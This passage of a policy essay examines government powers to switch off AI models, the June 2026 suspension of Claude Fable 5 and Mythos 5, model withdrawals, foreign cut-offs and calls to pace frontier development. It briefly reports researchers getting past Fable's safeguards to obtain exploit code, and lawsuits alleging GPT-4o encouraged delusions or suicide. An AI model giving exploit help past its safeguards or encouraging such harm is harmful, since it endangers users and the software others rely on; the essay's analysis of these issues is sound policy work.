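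Backup generators that keep a useful service running during a blackout also keep a dangerous one running when a government cuts its power, a drawback that advocates of fallbacks rarely mention. Any homes and shops on the data centre's power line would lose electricity while the AI system kept running.

O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that a Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to data centres in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts like those of 2021, when more than 200 people died after a winter storm. It still works if the data centres switch to their own generators, because that frees grid electricity for homes. But an order meant to stop an AI system would fail if the data centres did this, because the system could keep running.

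Colgan and colleagues also find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. They analyze only American authorities and facilities. Officials would also have to find the sites that run a model, which are smaller and more numerous than the sites where companies train frontier models.

### Would officials misuse the power?

The AI Kill Switch Act supports some of Thierer's fears. Officials would have to consult two other parts of the government but would not need approval from a judge or anyone else. Companies would have to be able to suspend accounts that officials identified as likely to break the law or even the companies' own terms of service, and an official could try to use that ability against a critic. An emergency order would still require one of the four triggers, but the fourth is so broad that an official could probably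 find an incident that meets it.

As safeguards, the department would have to report each order to Congress, and the company could challenge it in court. Sobel's amendment would add a faster political check by requiring the minister to explain the order to Parliament within a week. Lawmakers could go further by making every order expire after, say, seven days unless a judge renewed it. Officials could then act quickly but would have to justify a long shutdown.

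The episode with Anthropic's models also weakens the argument for having no shutdown law, because officials used a power that Congress had designed for another purpose. A narrow shutdown law might reduce misuse if it replaced these improvised orders, but it would add to the danger if officials could still choose whichever power had fewer safeguards. The Kill Switch Act would leave the older powers in place.

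### Would companies do only the minimum?

Thierer's warning about a false baseline resembles Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A company could satisfy the rules by installing a shutdown mechanism and never find out whether it would work in an emergency. The Kill Switch Act requires no drills, and the audits it specifically requires come only after an emergency order. Sobel's requirement for regular exercises answers this objection better.

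But companies can do more than a minimum standard requires. The standard would lower safety only if companies that now exceed it cut back to the minimum, and Thierer gives no evidence that they would. As with fallbacks, companies have little to gain by competing on shutdown mechanisms that customers can't judge.

*Reason* blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States, and Thierer sees a similar risk for AI. The comparison is loose, because the Kill Switch Act would not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. It would also cover only companies that had each earned at least $500 million from their systems. For them, the main burden may be the risk of losing the service for an unknown period.

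### What about models that run abroad?

An American shutdown order could reach an American company's computers in other countries, because the order would go to the company. It would not reach a Chinese company's servers. It also could not reach copies of a model that other people had already downloaded, even if the original developer obeyed at once.

An order that reaches only some systems may still be worthwhile. Suppose ten companies run similar models and one of them has a dangerous fault in its own software. Stopping that company removes the danger even if the other nine are abroad. If the fault is in a model that all ten use, stopping one might prevent only a tenth of the harm. If the fault would do 1,000 units of harm and the shutdown itself would do 50, the order would be worth giving in the first case if the danger were more than 5% likely, but in the second only if it were more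 than 50% likely.

The British government's amendments would close part of this gap by letting a minister order a company in Britain to stop using a foreign service. Such an order would protect the company from the risks of using the service, but it could not stop the service from attacking the company from outside. Ministers would also need to know which essential services use the foreign supplier, including indirectly through another company's software.

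### What would happen to the users?

Rand Paul's question about prescriptions is still the hardest for supporters of a shutdown law to answer. An order to shut down one model could disrupt hospitals, banks and small businesses at once. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes concerns about whether businesses that use the models could keep operating. The measures closest to a shutdown power differ widely in how they protect these users.

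| Measure | Who receives the order or uses the switch | Help for people who depend on the system |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI company | Notice where practicable, and officials must consider backups |
| Sobel's amendment | Data centre | No duty to provide a backup |
| British government's amendments | Essential service that uses the supplier | Time to comply, and ministers may order steps to limit disruption |
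| EU rule for high-risk systems | Person overseeing the system | System must halt in a safe state |

The Kill Switch Act's less drastic measures could prevent much of the harm if the department made them compulsory. Suppose a model has 1,000 business customers and only 200 use its ability to take actions on other computers. If the danger comes from that ability, disabling it would affect only those 200, and the other 800 could keep asking the model questions.

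Moving everyone to an earlier version could help too, but only if the earlier version doesn't share the fault and the company has kept it ready to run. Customers would also need to have tested their software with it. If a hospital discovered only during the switch that the older model read its prescription records differently, it might be safer without that model.

An AI company can't provide every kind of fallback. It can keep an older model, but only a hospital can employ enough pharmacists to check its prescriptions by hand. A law that applies only to AI companies therefore won't prevent all of the harm from a shutdown. Some rules already apply to users. Britain's 2018 regulations require operators of essential services to limit the effects of incidents so that services can continue, though it is unclear whether a government-ordered shutdown would count as an incident. The EU requires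 banks to have plans to stop using the technology suppliers that support their critical functions.

Officials could also give users time to prepare, but a dangerous system would keep doing harm during the delay. Suppose it does 10 units of harm an hour, and stopping it at once would do its users 200 units of harm. With six hours' notice, they could reduce that to 80. The delay would add 60 units of harm but prevent 120, so it would be worthwhile. If the system did 30 units an hour, the delay would add 180 and still prevent only 120, so officials should stop it immediately.

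Users who already had a working fallback might lose only 80 even without notice, so officials could stop the system at once in either case. Within months of becoming law, the Kill Switch Act would require AI companies, but not their customers, to prepare for a shutdown.

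## When someone else controls the switch

An American shutdown law would let American officials stop AI models that companies and hospitals in many other countries use. Those users can't vote for the officials and would have little chance of appealing a shutdown. Some of them lost access to two models in June 2026, when the US government used existing export rules to cut off foreigners.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

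Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security flaws in important software. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

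Anthropic therefore couldn't comply just by blocking connections from abroad. It had to know each user's nationality, which an email address and payment card don't show. This was harder with business customers, because a company's software might send requests to Fable on behalf of staff from ten countries. National Law Review warned that even indirect use by a foreign employee could count as an export.

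The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. With a month's notice, it might have been able to verify some customers and keep serving them. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

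The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the order prevented little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have had other reasons. The news site Semafor reported concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

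IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* rejects the idea that the order was a "kill switch" for Europe, but criticises it for sorting people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. Under the order, an American criminal could keep using the models, but a French engineer protecting a power grid could not.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

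### Who lost access, and what they lost

Foreign security teams lost less from the order than some reports suggested. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) said the order had blocked Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency from using Mythos. But the three had joined Project Glasswing only about ten days earlier. Shin's *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership in jeopardy* (2026) and Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that they had received login details but were not yet actively using the model.

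Reports conflict over which organisations in Europe lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among them, but also said that Anthropic had still been in talks with ENISA days before the order. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had described the agency's access as a plan. A month later the European Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA therefore lost access that it had been promised but had not yet received. The claim that NATO lost access appears in the same sentence as the mistake about ENISA, so it needs better evidence.

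Most users could switch to another model the same evening. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, as did its competitors' models. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a small developer, RAXXO Studios, described moving its automated work to Opus 4.8, but it also said it had used Fable for six days, when the model had been available for only three. Hua's study of developers who lost one model and mostly switched to another is better evidence that programmers could cope.

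Neither of Anthropic's two announcements gave a figure for the losses. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company says similar government action could happen again and damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reuters reported no figure for June.

Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* expected little immediate damage because Fable had been live for only three days. For the same reason, the episode provides little evidence of how much people depend on AI. Suppose a company gets 100 units of value a day from the newest model, 95 from the previous one and none without AI. It would lose 5 units a day without the newest model and 100 without any model. In June, customers faced only the smaller loss, and they had not had time to dismiss staff or redesign their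 work around Fable. A cut-off of all of Anthropic's models after a year of heavy use would be a much better test of dependence.

The episode is stronger evidence about who controls the switch. Britain's government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. More than 100 cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries, who had no power to lift the restrictions themselves, signed a letter asking Washington to do so, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes.

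### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Companies also withdraw models without being ordered to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model colder. Some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and others had built their working routines around it. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later said suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

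OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice and despite renewed protests from users. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how common the attachment was, because only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people.

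Users' attachment to a system makes it harder to switch off, and ordinary fallbacks don't solve this problem. A programmer who loses one model can use another that writes equally good code, but someone who misses a particular companion may not want a substitute, however capable. This can matter for safety. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, several families had sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged delusions or suicide. OpenAI had not presented the August removal as an emergency safety measure, but an emergency removal could provoke the same protests, and the most upset users might include people the model was harming.

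### Foreign cloud services

European governments were worried about American suppliers well before the order on Fable. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

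European decisions can cut off people outside Europe too. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended Nayara's email and other services in India, although India had not imposed the sanctions. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within about ten days.

To reassure European customers, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep a backup copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use. But a court case could take longer than customers can wait, and to use the backup, the partners would need data centres and engineers who knew how to run the code.

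Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) points out that a domestic dispute is enough for a government to cut off a supplier's foreign customers, even if it isn't hostile to them. Anthropic had been in conflict with the Trump administration for months before the order, after refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the order, but customers abroad would have lost access either way.

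### Governments that cut off their own citizens

Governments also cut off internet access in their own countries. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, more than in any earlier year. Myanmar had 85 and India 84. Officials often say they are preventing violence or exam cheating, but many shutdowns coincide with protests, elections or fighting, when people most need information.

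Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, estimated that internet shutdowns cost $7.7 billion in 2024 and $19.7 billion in 2025. Russia accounted for about $12 billion of the 2025 figure. Such estimates come from formulas based on the size of a country's economy and how much of it relies on the internet. They may be too high where people only postpone a purchase, and they leave out harms such as a missed call to a doctor.

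The Russian government justified many of its mobile internet shutdowns as a defence against Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate. Even if the shutdowns worked, the people who lost card payments and taxi apps had no way to judge whether the benefit justified the disruption. The authorities then drew up a list of approved services that would keep working during a shutdown. The list makes each shutdown less disruptive, as a fallback does, but it also lets the government decide which websites people can still reach.

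Afghanistan's Taliban government shut down the communications network across almost the whole country for about two days from 29 September 2025. The shutdown stopped banking and flights and left aid workers struggling to reach one another. The country had no adequate substitute for the network, even though its own government controlled the switch.

### What each remedy costs

A country that fears a foreign cut-off can support a domestic supplier. South Korea is funding a national project to develop its own AI models, and Britain has announced a £500 million fund for "sovereign AI". But Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told The Korea Times that replacing the leading foreign models would be extremely difficult. Mishcon de Reya found no British model that could compete with Fable or Mythos. A domestic supplier also leaves people exposed to their own government, as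 the internet shutdowns show.

The German Marshall Fund thinks Europe cannot achieve full technological independence. It expects governments to move national security data to European systems first, while businesses continue to use American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency, for example, is replacing the American software company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French firm. Starting with national security limits the expense to work where a cut-off would be especially dangerous.

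Countries can also bargain for access. Lim suggests that South Korea use its strength in making computer chips, which every advanced AI model needs. But South Korean companies would lose sales if the country carried out a threat to withhold chips.

Notice periods protect customers mainly from the supplier's own decisions. A promise of six months' notice would have helped people who used GPT-4o for work, but it could not have delayed a government order that took effect the same evening. Mishcon de Reya notes that most agreements with AI companies let the supplier suspend service to comply with regulations. Customers could negotiate compensation for a suspension, but that would not keep their own services running.

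Using several suppliers worked well in June because the order covered only two models. It would work less well against a broader order, since the leading American companies all answer to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Customers also have to test each model on their own work, and may need to check that switching doesn't break their data-handling rules.

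Open-weight models offer more protection. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. A foreign government can't stop such a copy by ordering the developer to shut it down, and the copy keeps working when the internet is down. The cost of running a model depends on its size. A model with eight billion weights, each stored in half a byte, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and fits on a laptop. A model with a trillion weights stored the same way needs 500 gigabytes, which requires several expensive chips and people who can maintain them.

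| Remedy | Would it have helped Fable's users in June 2026? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic supplier | Yes, if its model was good enough | Very expensive, and its own government can stop it |
| Open-weight model run locally | Yes, for many tasks | Hardware, staff and usually a less capable model |
| Contract with a notice period | No | Does not bind governments |
| Several suppliers | Yes | Extra testing, and many share one government |

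A company doesn't have to use its local model every day. Suppose it gets 100 units of value a year from a foreign model and would get 90 from a local one. Using only the local model costs it 10 units every year. If it keeps the local model ready as a standby, at a cost of 2 units a year, it can use the better model until somebody cuts it off. A three-month cut-off would cost it 25 units with no standby and 2.5 with one. The standby therefore saves 22.5 units per cut-off, and is worth having if the chance of one in any year is above

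2 / 22.5 = 9%.

Abandoning the foreign model would be better than keeping it without a standby only if the chance of a cut-off were above 40%. It would never be better than keeping the model with a standby. The result changes if the company fears something worse than a cut-off, such as a foreign government reading its data.

### Local copies are hard to recall

Running a model locally protects it from a hostile government, but also from a justified recall. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted a copy for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already saved and shared them.

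If 10,000 organisations hold a model and 99% of them delete it when asked, 100 still have it, and any of them can make more copies. The people most likely to keep a dangerous model include those who want to misuse it. Local copies are also hard to fix. Anthropic could add its new filter to Fable for every user at once because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Someone running a downloaded model can ignore an update or remove the safeguards.

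A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to judge how dangerous the model is before publishing the weights. The developer could run the model only on its own servers for the first year, then publish the weights if no serious problem appeared. Customers could still be cut off during that year, and a year of ordinary use might not reveal every danger. Another compromise is to install the model on customers' computers with a licence that expires unless the developer renews it. This protects customers from a sudden loss of connection, but the developer can still switch the model off by not renewing the licence, and any government that can give the developer orders can make it do so.

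Withholding a model also does less good if someone else publishes one that is almost as capable. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models, which American export controls can't restrict, can do most of what Fable does.

The conflict between local control and recall is mildest for routine work. A hospital that uses AI to summarise notes could keep an older open-weight model as a backup. A somewhat worse summary is better than none, and the model would give attackers little they don't already have. But a team that defends a power grid may need a model as good as Mythos at finding security flaws, and a copy of that model could do great damage if it leaked.

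## Whether a society can step back from automation while others go on

A country that runs AI on its own computers is safe from a foreign order to switch it off, but it may still be unable to use less AI than its rivals. If they automate and it doesn't, they may take its customers or build a stronger army. Butler's character thought this pressure would trap whole societies, and Mechanize's founders say it makes full automation inevitable.

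### Why both sides automate

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states put their own strength first to stay safe, because there is no authority above them. They also expect AI that can do people's work to become a source of economic power, since a country with enough chips could expand its workforce without needing more people. They think voluntary pauses by companies can't change this.

The argument is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Countries A and B each choose between limiting automation and automating as much as they can. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

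| | B limits automation | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A limits automation | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A automates | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B limits automation, A gets 10 by automating and 8 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 5 by automating and 2 by holding back. A therefore automates regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 5, although each would get 8 if both held back.

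This result assumes that one side's automation hurts the side that holds back, as it may when the two compete for customers or territory. It also assumes that nobody can enforce a treaty between them, and that they choose only once. If they choose again every year, A gains 2 in the year it breaks a promise to hold back, then loses 3 in every later year because B automates too. The promise can therefore hold, as long as B finds out quickly and a year's lead doesn't settle the contest. A year's lead in AI might settle it, if each model helps to build the next.

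The payoffs also leave out dependence. A country that automates heavily has more to lose from a cyberattack, a shared software fault or a foreign cut-off. The next table subtracts that potential loss from the payoff of any side that automates.

| Cost of dependence | If B limits automation, A gets | If B automates, A gets | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 by limiting, 10 by automating | 2 by limiting, 5 by automating | Both automate |
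| 2.5 | 8 by limiting, 7.5 by automating | 2 by limiting, 2.5 by automating | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 4 | 8 by limiting, 6 by automating | 2 by limiting, 1 by automating | Both limit automation |

If the cost is above 3, a country should hold back even if its rival doesn't. If it is between 2 and 3, each country wants to hold back only if the other will, so restraint depends on trust.

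Leaders may not take full account of this expected damage. Expected damage of 2.5 units could represent a one-in-ten chance of a failure that would do 25 units of damage. A president who expects to leave office before such a failure has little reason to worry about it.

Rivals can also deliberately make it riskier for a state to press ahead with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that fears another's bid for dominance through AI may threaten to sabotage it, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Such threats might deter a race for superintelligence, but states are unlikely to strike a rival over everyday automation, such as in call centres.

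### Why waiting makes retreat harder

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the switch-off threshold, this means the cost of stopping, C, is lowest when people know least about the harm, H. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people could still correct later, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem.

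Lock-in can make it harder to give up a technology even if nobody wants to keep it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economist Paul David, uses the keyboard as an example. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout, so neither had a good reason to switch alone.

W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed mathematically how small early advantages can decide which technology wins. Suppose half of a bank's customers value service from people at 10 and an automated service at 6, while the other half have the opposite preference. Each existing user of a service adds 0.5 to its value, perhaps because the bank opens more branches or improves the app. Once the automated service leads by more than eight users, even customers who prefer people will choose it. Their choices widen the lead, so no new customer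 ever picks service from people. If more of the early customers had happened to prefer people, the result could have been the opposite.

The QWERTY keyboard is a disputed example of people getting stuck with an inferior technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the best-known trials favouring the Dvorak layout were unreliable. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak, people kept it because switching wasn't worth the trouble.

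Lock-in is also easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody gains by cheating once everyone has moved. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right one morning in September 1967, and no driver had a reason to switch back. A treaty to limit automation would need continuing checks, since each country might still gain by breaking it.

### Voting goes back to paper

After the disputed presidential count in Florida in 2000, Congress gave states more than $3 billion to modernise their elections. Many bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record. In 2006, about 18,000 ballots cast in Sarasota County, Florida, showed no vote in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Officials had no paper ballots to recount, so they couldn't tell whether voters had skipped the race or the machines had lost their choices.

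Florida passed a law the next year to bring back paper ballots and spent about $28 million on the change, and most of its voters used paper in 2008. Virginia moved faster, withdrawing approval for its last paperless machines in September 2017, two months before it elected a governor. By 2024 about 98% of American votes had a paper record. Scanners still count most of them, but officials can check the machine totals against the paper.

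About nine in ten Dutch voters used voting machines in 2006, when campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with one in minutes. The government then imposed a moratorium, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*, and Dutch voters have marked their ballots in pencil since 2009. Counting is slower as a result, and the paperwork is awkward. The ballot papers are so large that at least eleven municipalities planned to try a smaller, A3 version in March 2026.

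Ireland tried electronic voting machines in three of its 42 constituencies in 2002 and bought enough for the whole country, but public opposition stopped it from using them more widely. It dropped the plan in 2009, after spending about €55 million, and later sold the machines as scrap for about €70,000.

Germany gave up its voting machines without any evidence that they had miscounted. It first used them in the 1999 European election, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal returning officer. By the 2005 federal election, 39 voting districts had them (Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009)). Two voters challenged that election, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably, without expert knowledge. The machines did not meet this requirement.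 The court let the 2005 result stand, and Germany has voted on paper since.

Judges could apply the German court's test without waiting for harm, which would avoid part of Collingridge's dilemma. The judgment covers only elections, but a legislature could set a similar rule for AI that decides who gets a benefit or a prison sentence. Such a rule would, however, exclude many systems that work well.

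### Sextants and throttles

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, the skill of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Navy had dropped the rest of its training in the skill by 2006. It began teaching ships' navigators again in 2011, and the Academy followed in 2015, because an enemy could jam satellite signals or attack the computers that use them.

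The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, so the Navy could draw on its course. The sextant, accurate clock and printed tables it requires are also cheap. But the first students at the Naval Academy had only a few hours of lessons, and the evidence on skill loss suggests that they would need practice at sea to become proficient. A navigator with a sextant can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two. That is enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a narrow harbour in fog, so the Navy kept satellite navigation for everyday use.

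On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. While moving the throttle controls from one touchscreen console to another, the crew had also moved the steering without noticing, and the helmsman thought he had lost it. A sailor then slowed only one propeller because the screen no longer linked the two throttles, and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

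The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, put most of the blame on poor training and oversight by the Navy. But when the Navy asked crews about their controls, many wanted physical throttles, which a sailor can check by sight or touch. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touchscreen system, starting the following year, but it kept the rest of the digital controls. The damage to the McCain came to more than $100 million, so the new throttles would pay for themselves by preventing just a few accidents.

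### Copper telephone lines

Copper telephone lines carry electricity from the exchange, so a simple corded phone works in a power cut. A phone that runs through a broadband router stops working when the router loses power, unless the customer has a backup battery. Staff in Irish hospitals fell back on analogue lines in 2021.

BT, Britain's largest telephone company, planned to close its old network by the end of 2025. It postponed the closure to January 2027 after several alarms that older and disabled people use to call for help failed when customers moved to digital lines. Ofcom, the regulator, expects phone companies to give customers who depend on a landline a way to call emergency services for at least the first hour of a power cut. Much of Spain lost power for far longer than that in April 2025. In the United States, AT&T plans to retire most of its copper network by the end of 2029.

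The companies have good reasons. Nobody makes some of the spare parts any more, the old exchanges break down more often, and fibre is faster and uses less electricity. The cost per customer also rises as people leave. A network that costs £100 million a year to run costs £10 per customer when it has ten million customers, but £100 per customer once nine million have left.

A government can reprint ballot papers in weeks, but restoring a copper telephone network would mean laying cables, reopening exchanges and training engineers to run equipment that factories no longer make. Putting larger batteries in homes and phone masts would be cheaper. A country can therefore recover much of the protection it lost against power cuts, though probably not by rebuilding the old network.

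### What the successful retreats shared

| Retreat | From the trigger to the change | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, paper ballots | About 2 years after the disputed race | Scanners that count the ballots |
| Netherlands, paper ballots | About 3 years after the demonstration | Software that adds up local results |
| Germany, paper ballots | About 4 years after the 2005 election | Computers that report results |
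| US Navy, celestial navigation | 5 to 9 years after training ended | Satellite navigation |
| US Navy, throttles | About 3 years after the collision | Other digital controls |

None of these institutions gave up computers entirely. They restored the part that people needed to check the machine or to manage without it.

The old methods had also survived in some places. American voters who couldn't get to a polling station were still mailing paper ballots, and the Merchant Marine Academy still taught navigation. Sweden's law on cash likewise tries to preserve an old method while some shops still accept it.

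In every case, public bodies had bought the machines, could decide to replace them, and faced little competitive pressure against doing so. A county with paper ballots doesn't lose voters to a county with touchscreens, and a destroyer with physical throttles is no slower. Each of these countries would have wanted to step back whatever its neighbours did, so none faced a prisoner's dilemma.

The cases therefore prove that institutions can reverse automation, but they are weak evidence that institutions can do so under strong competition. Because these reversals all succeeded, they also can't show how often people wanted to go back and failed.

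Companies sometimes step back from automation even in a competitive market. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said the company's focus on cost had lowered quality, and it began hiring people again, though AI still handled most enquiries. Klarna could do this because better service might win customers. A company would find it much harder to hire people for a benefit its customers couldn't see, such as having a fallback.

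Most of the knowledge needed to work without AI survives in 2026, because most occupations still have experienced people who learned their work without it, but this may not last. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts that institutions run largely by AI would lose the ability to contest its decisions within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. These figures are speculative because they come from a simulation of an imagined future.

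A society can step back from AI more easily where the state pays for the work and faces little competition. A government could take AI out of its courts or benefits offices without other countries' agreement, and would lose mainly money and speed. State-funded hospitals and schools are in a similar position. Armies are also state-funded, but they face the strongest competition of all. Software companies have neither a public buyer nor protection from competition, and the companies that build frontier models compete directly with one another.

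### The calls for pacing in 2026

Many people at those companies describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they think a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk one alone. They also fear losing the lead to China. In June, Anthropic leaders Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had argued that a pause would need several companies in different countries to follow common rules. They accepted that the pause could break down if one side feared falling behind, according to DigiconAsia.

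In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that the companies want an outside body to verify that everyone is slowing down at the same time. Such verification is what allows a promise to hold in the repeated version of the game.

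In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the letter partly because people who disagree about the danger can all sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the letter understates the risk. He doubts that the security measures it mentions could contain self-improving AI.

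Amodei called for a slower pace of development in an essay on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told them to slow down, then. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they could do so without anyone's permission. He added that slowing down would benefit them, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want reliable models.

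If Sacks is right about the benefits, racing harms the companies enough that each should hold back for its own sake, as in the last row of the dependence table. But he treats two rivals as if they were one. Either could still fear that the other would race ahead, a worry Sacks dismisses as a pretext for forming a cartel. An agreement between them to hold back might also break competition law.

Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. Vice President JD Vance thought AI companies' request for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had named a model it would delay. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six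 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law. He calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, external evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. The government could also block models it considered unsafe. Amodei still opposes a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

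Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which supports Sacks's claim that a leading company can slow down a little on its own. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this wait hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days each time would then add 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would add about 12 to 18 months.

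Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI says even the longer wait may be too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, who argue that regulators can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Checking models one at a time could therefore lead regulators to approve dangerous ones. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would do none of what the essay describes. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his priorities, and Anthropic's response to the next strong bill will be a fair test of that promise.

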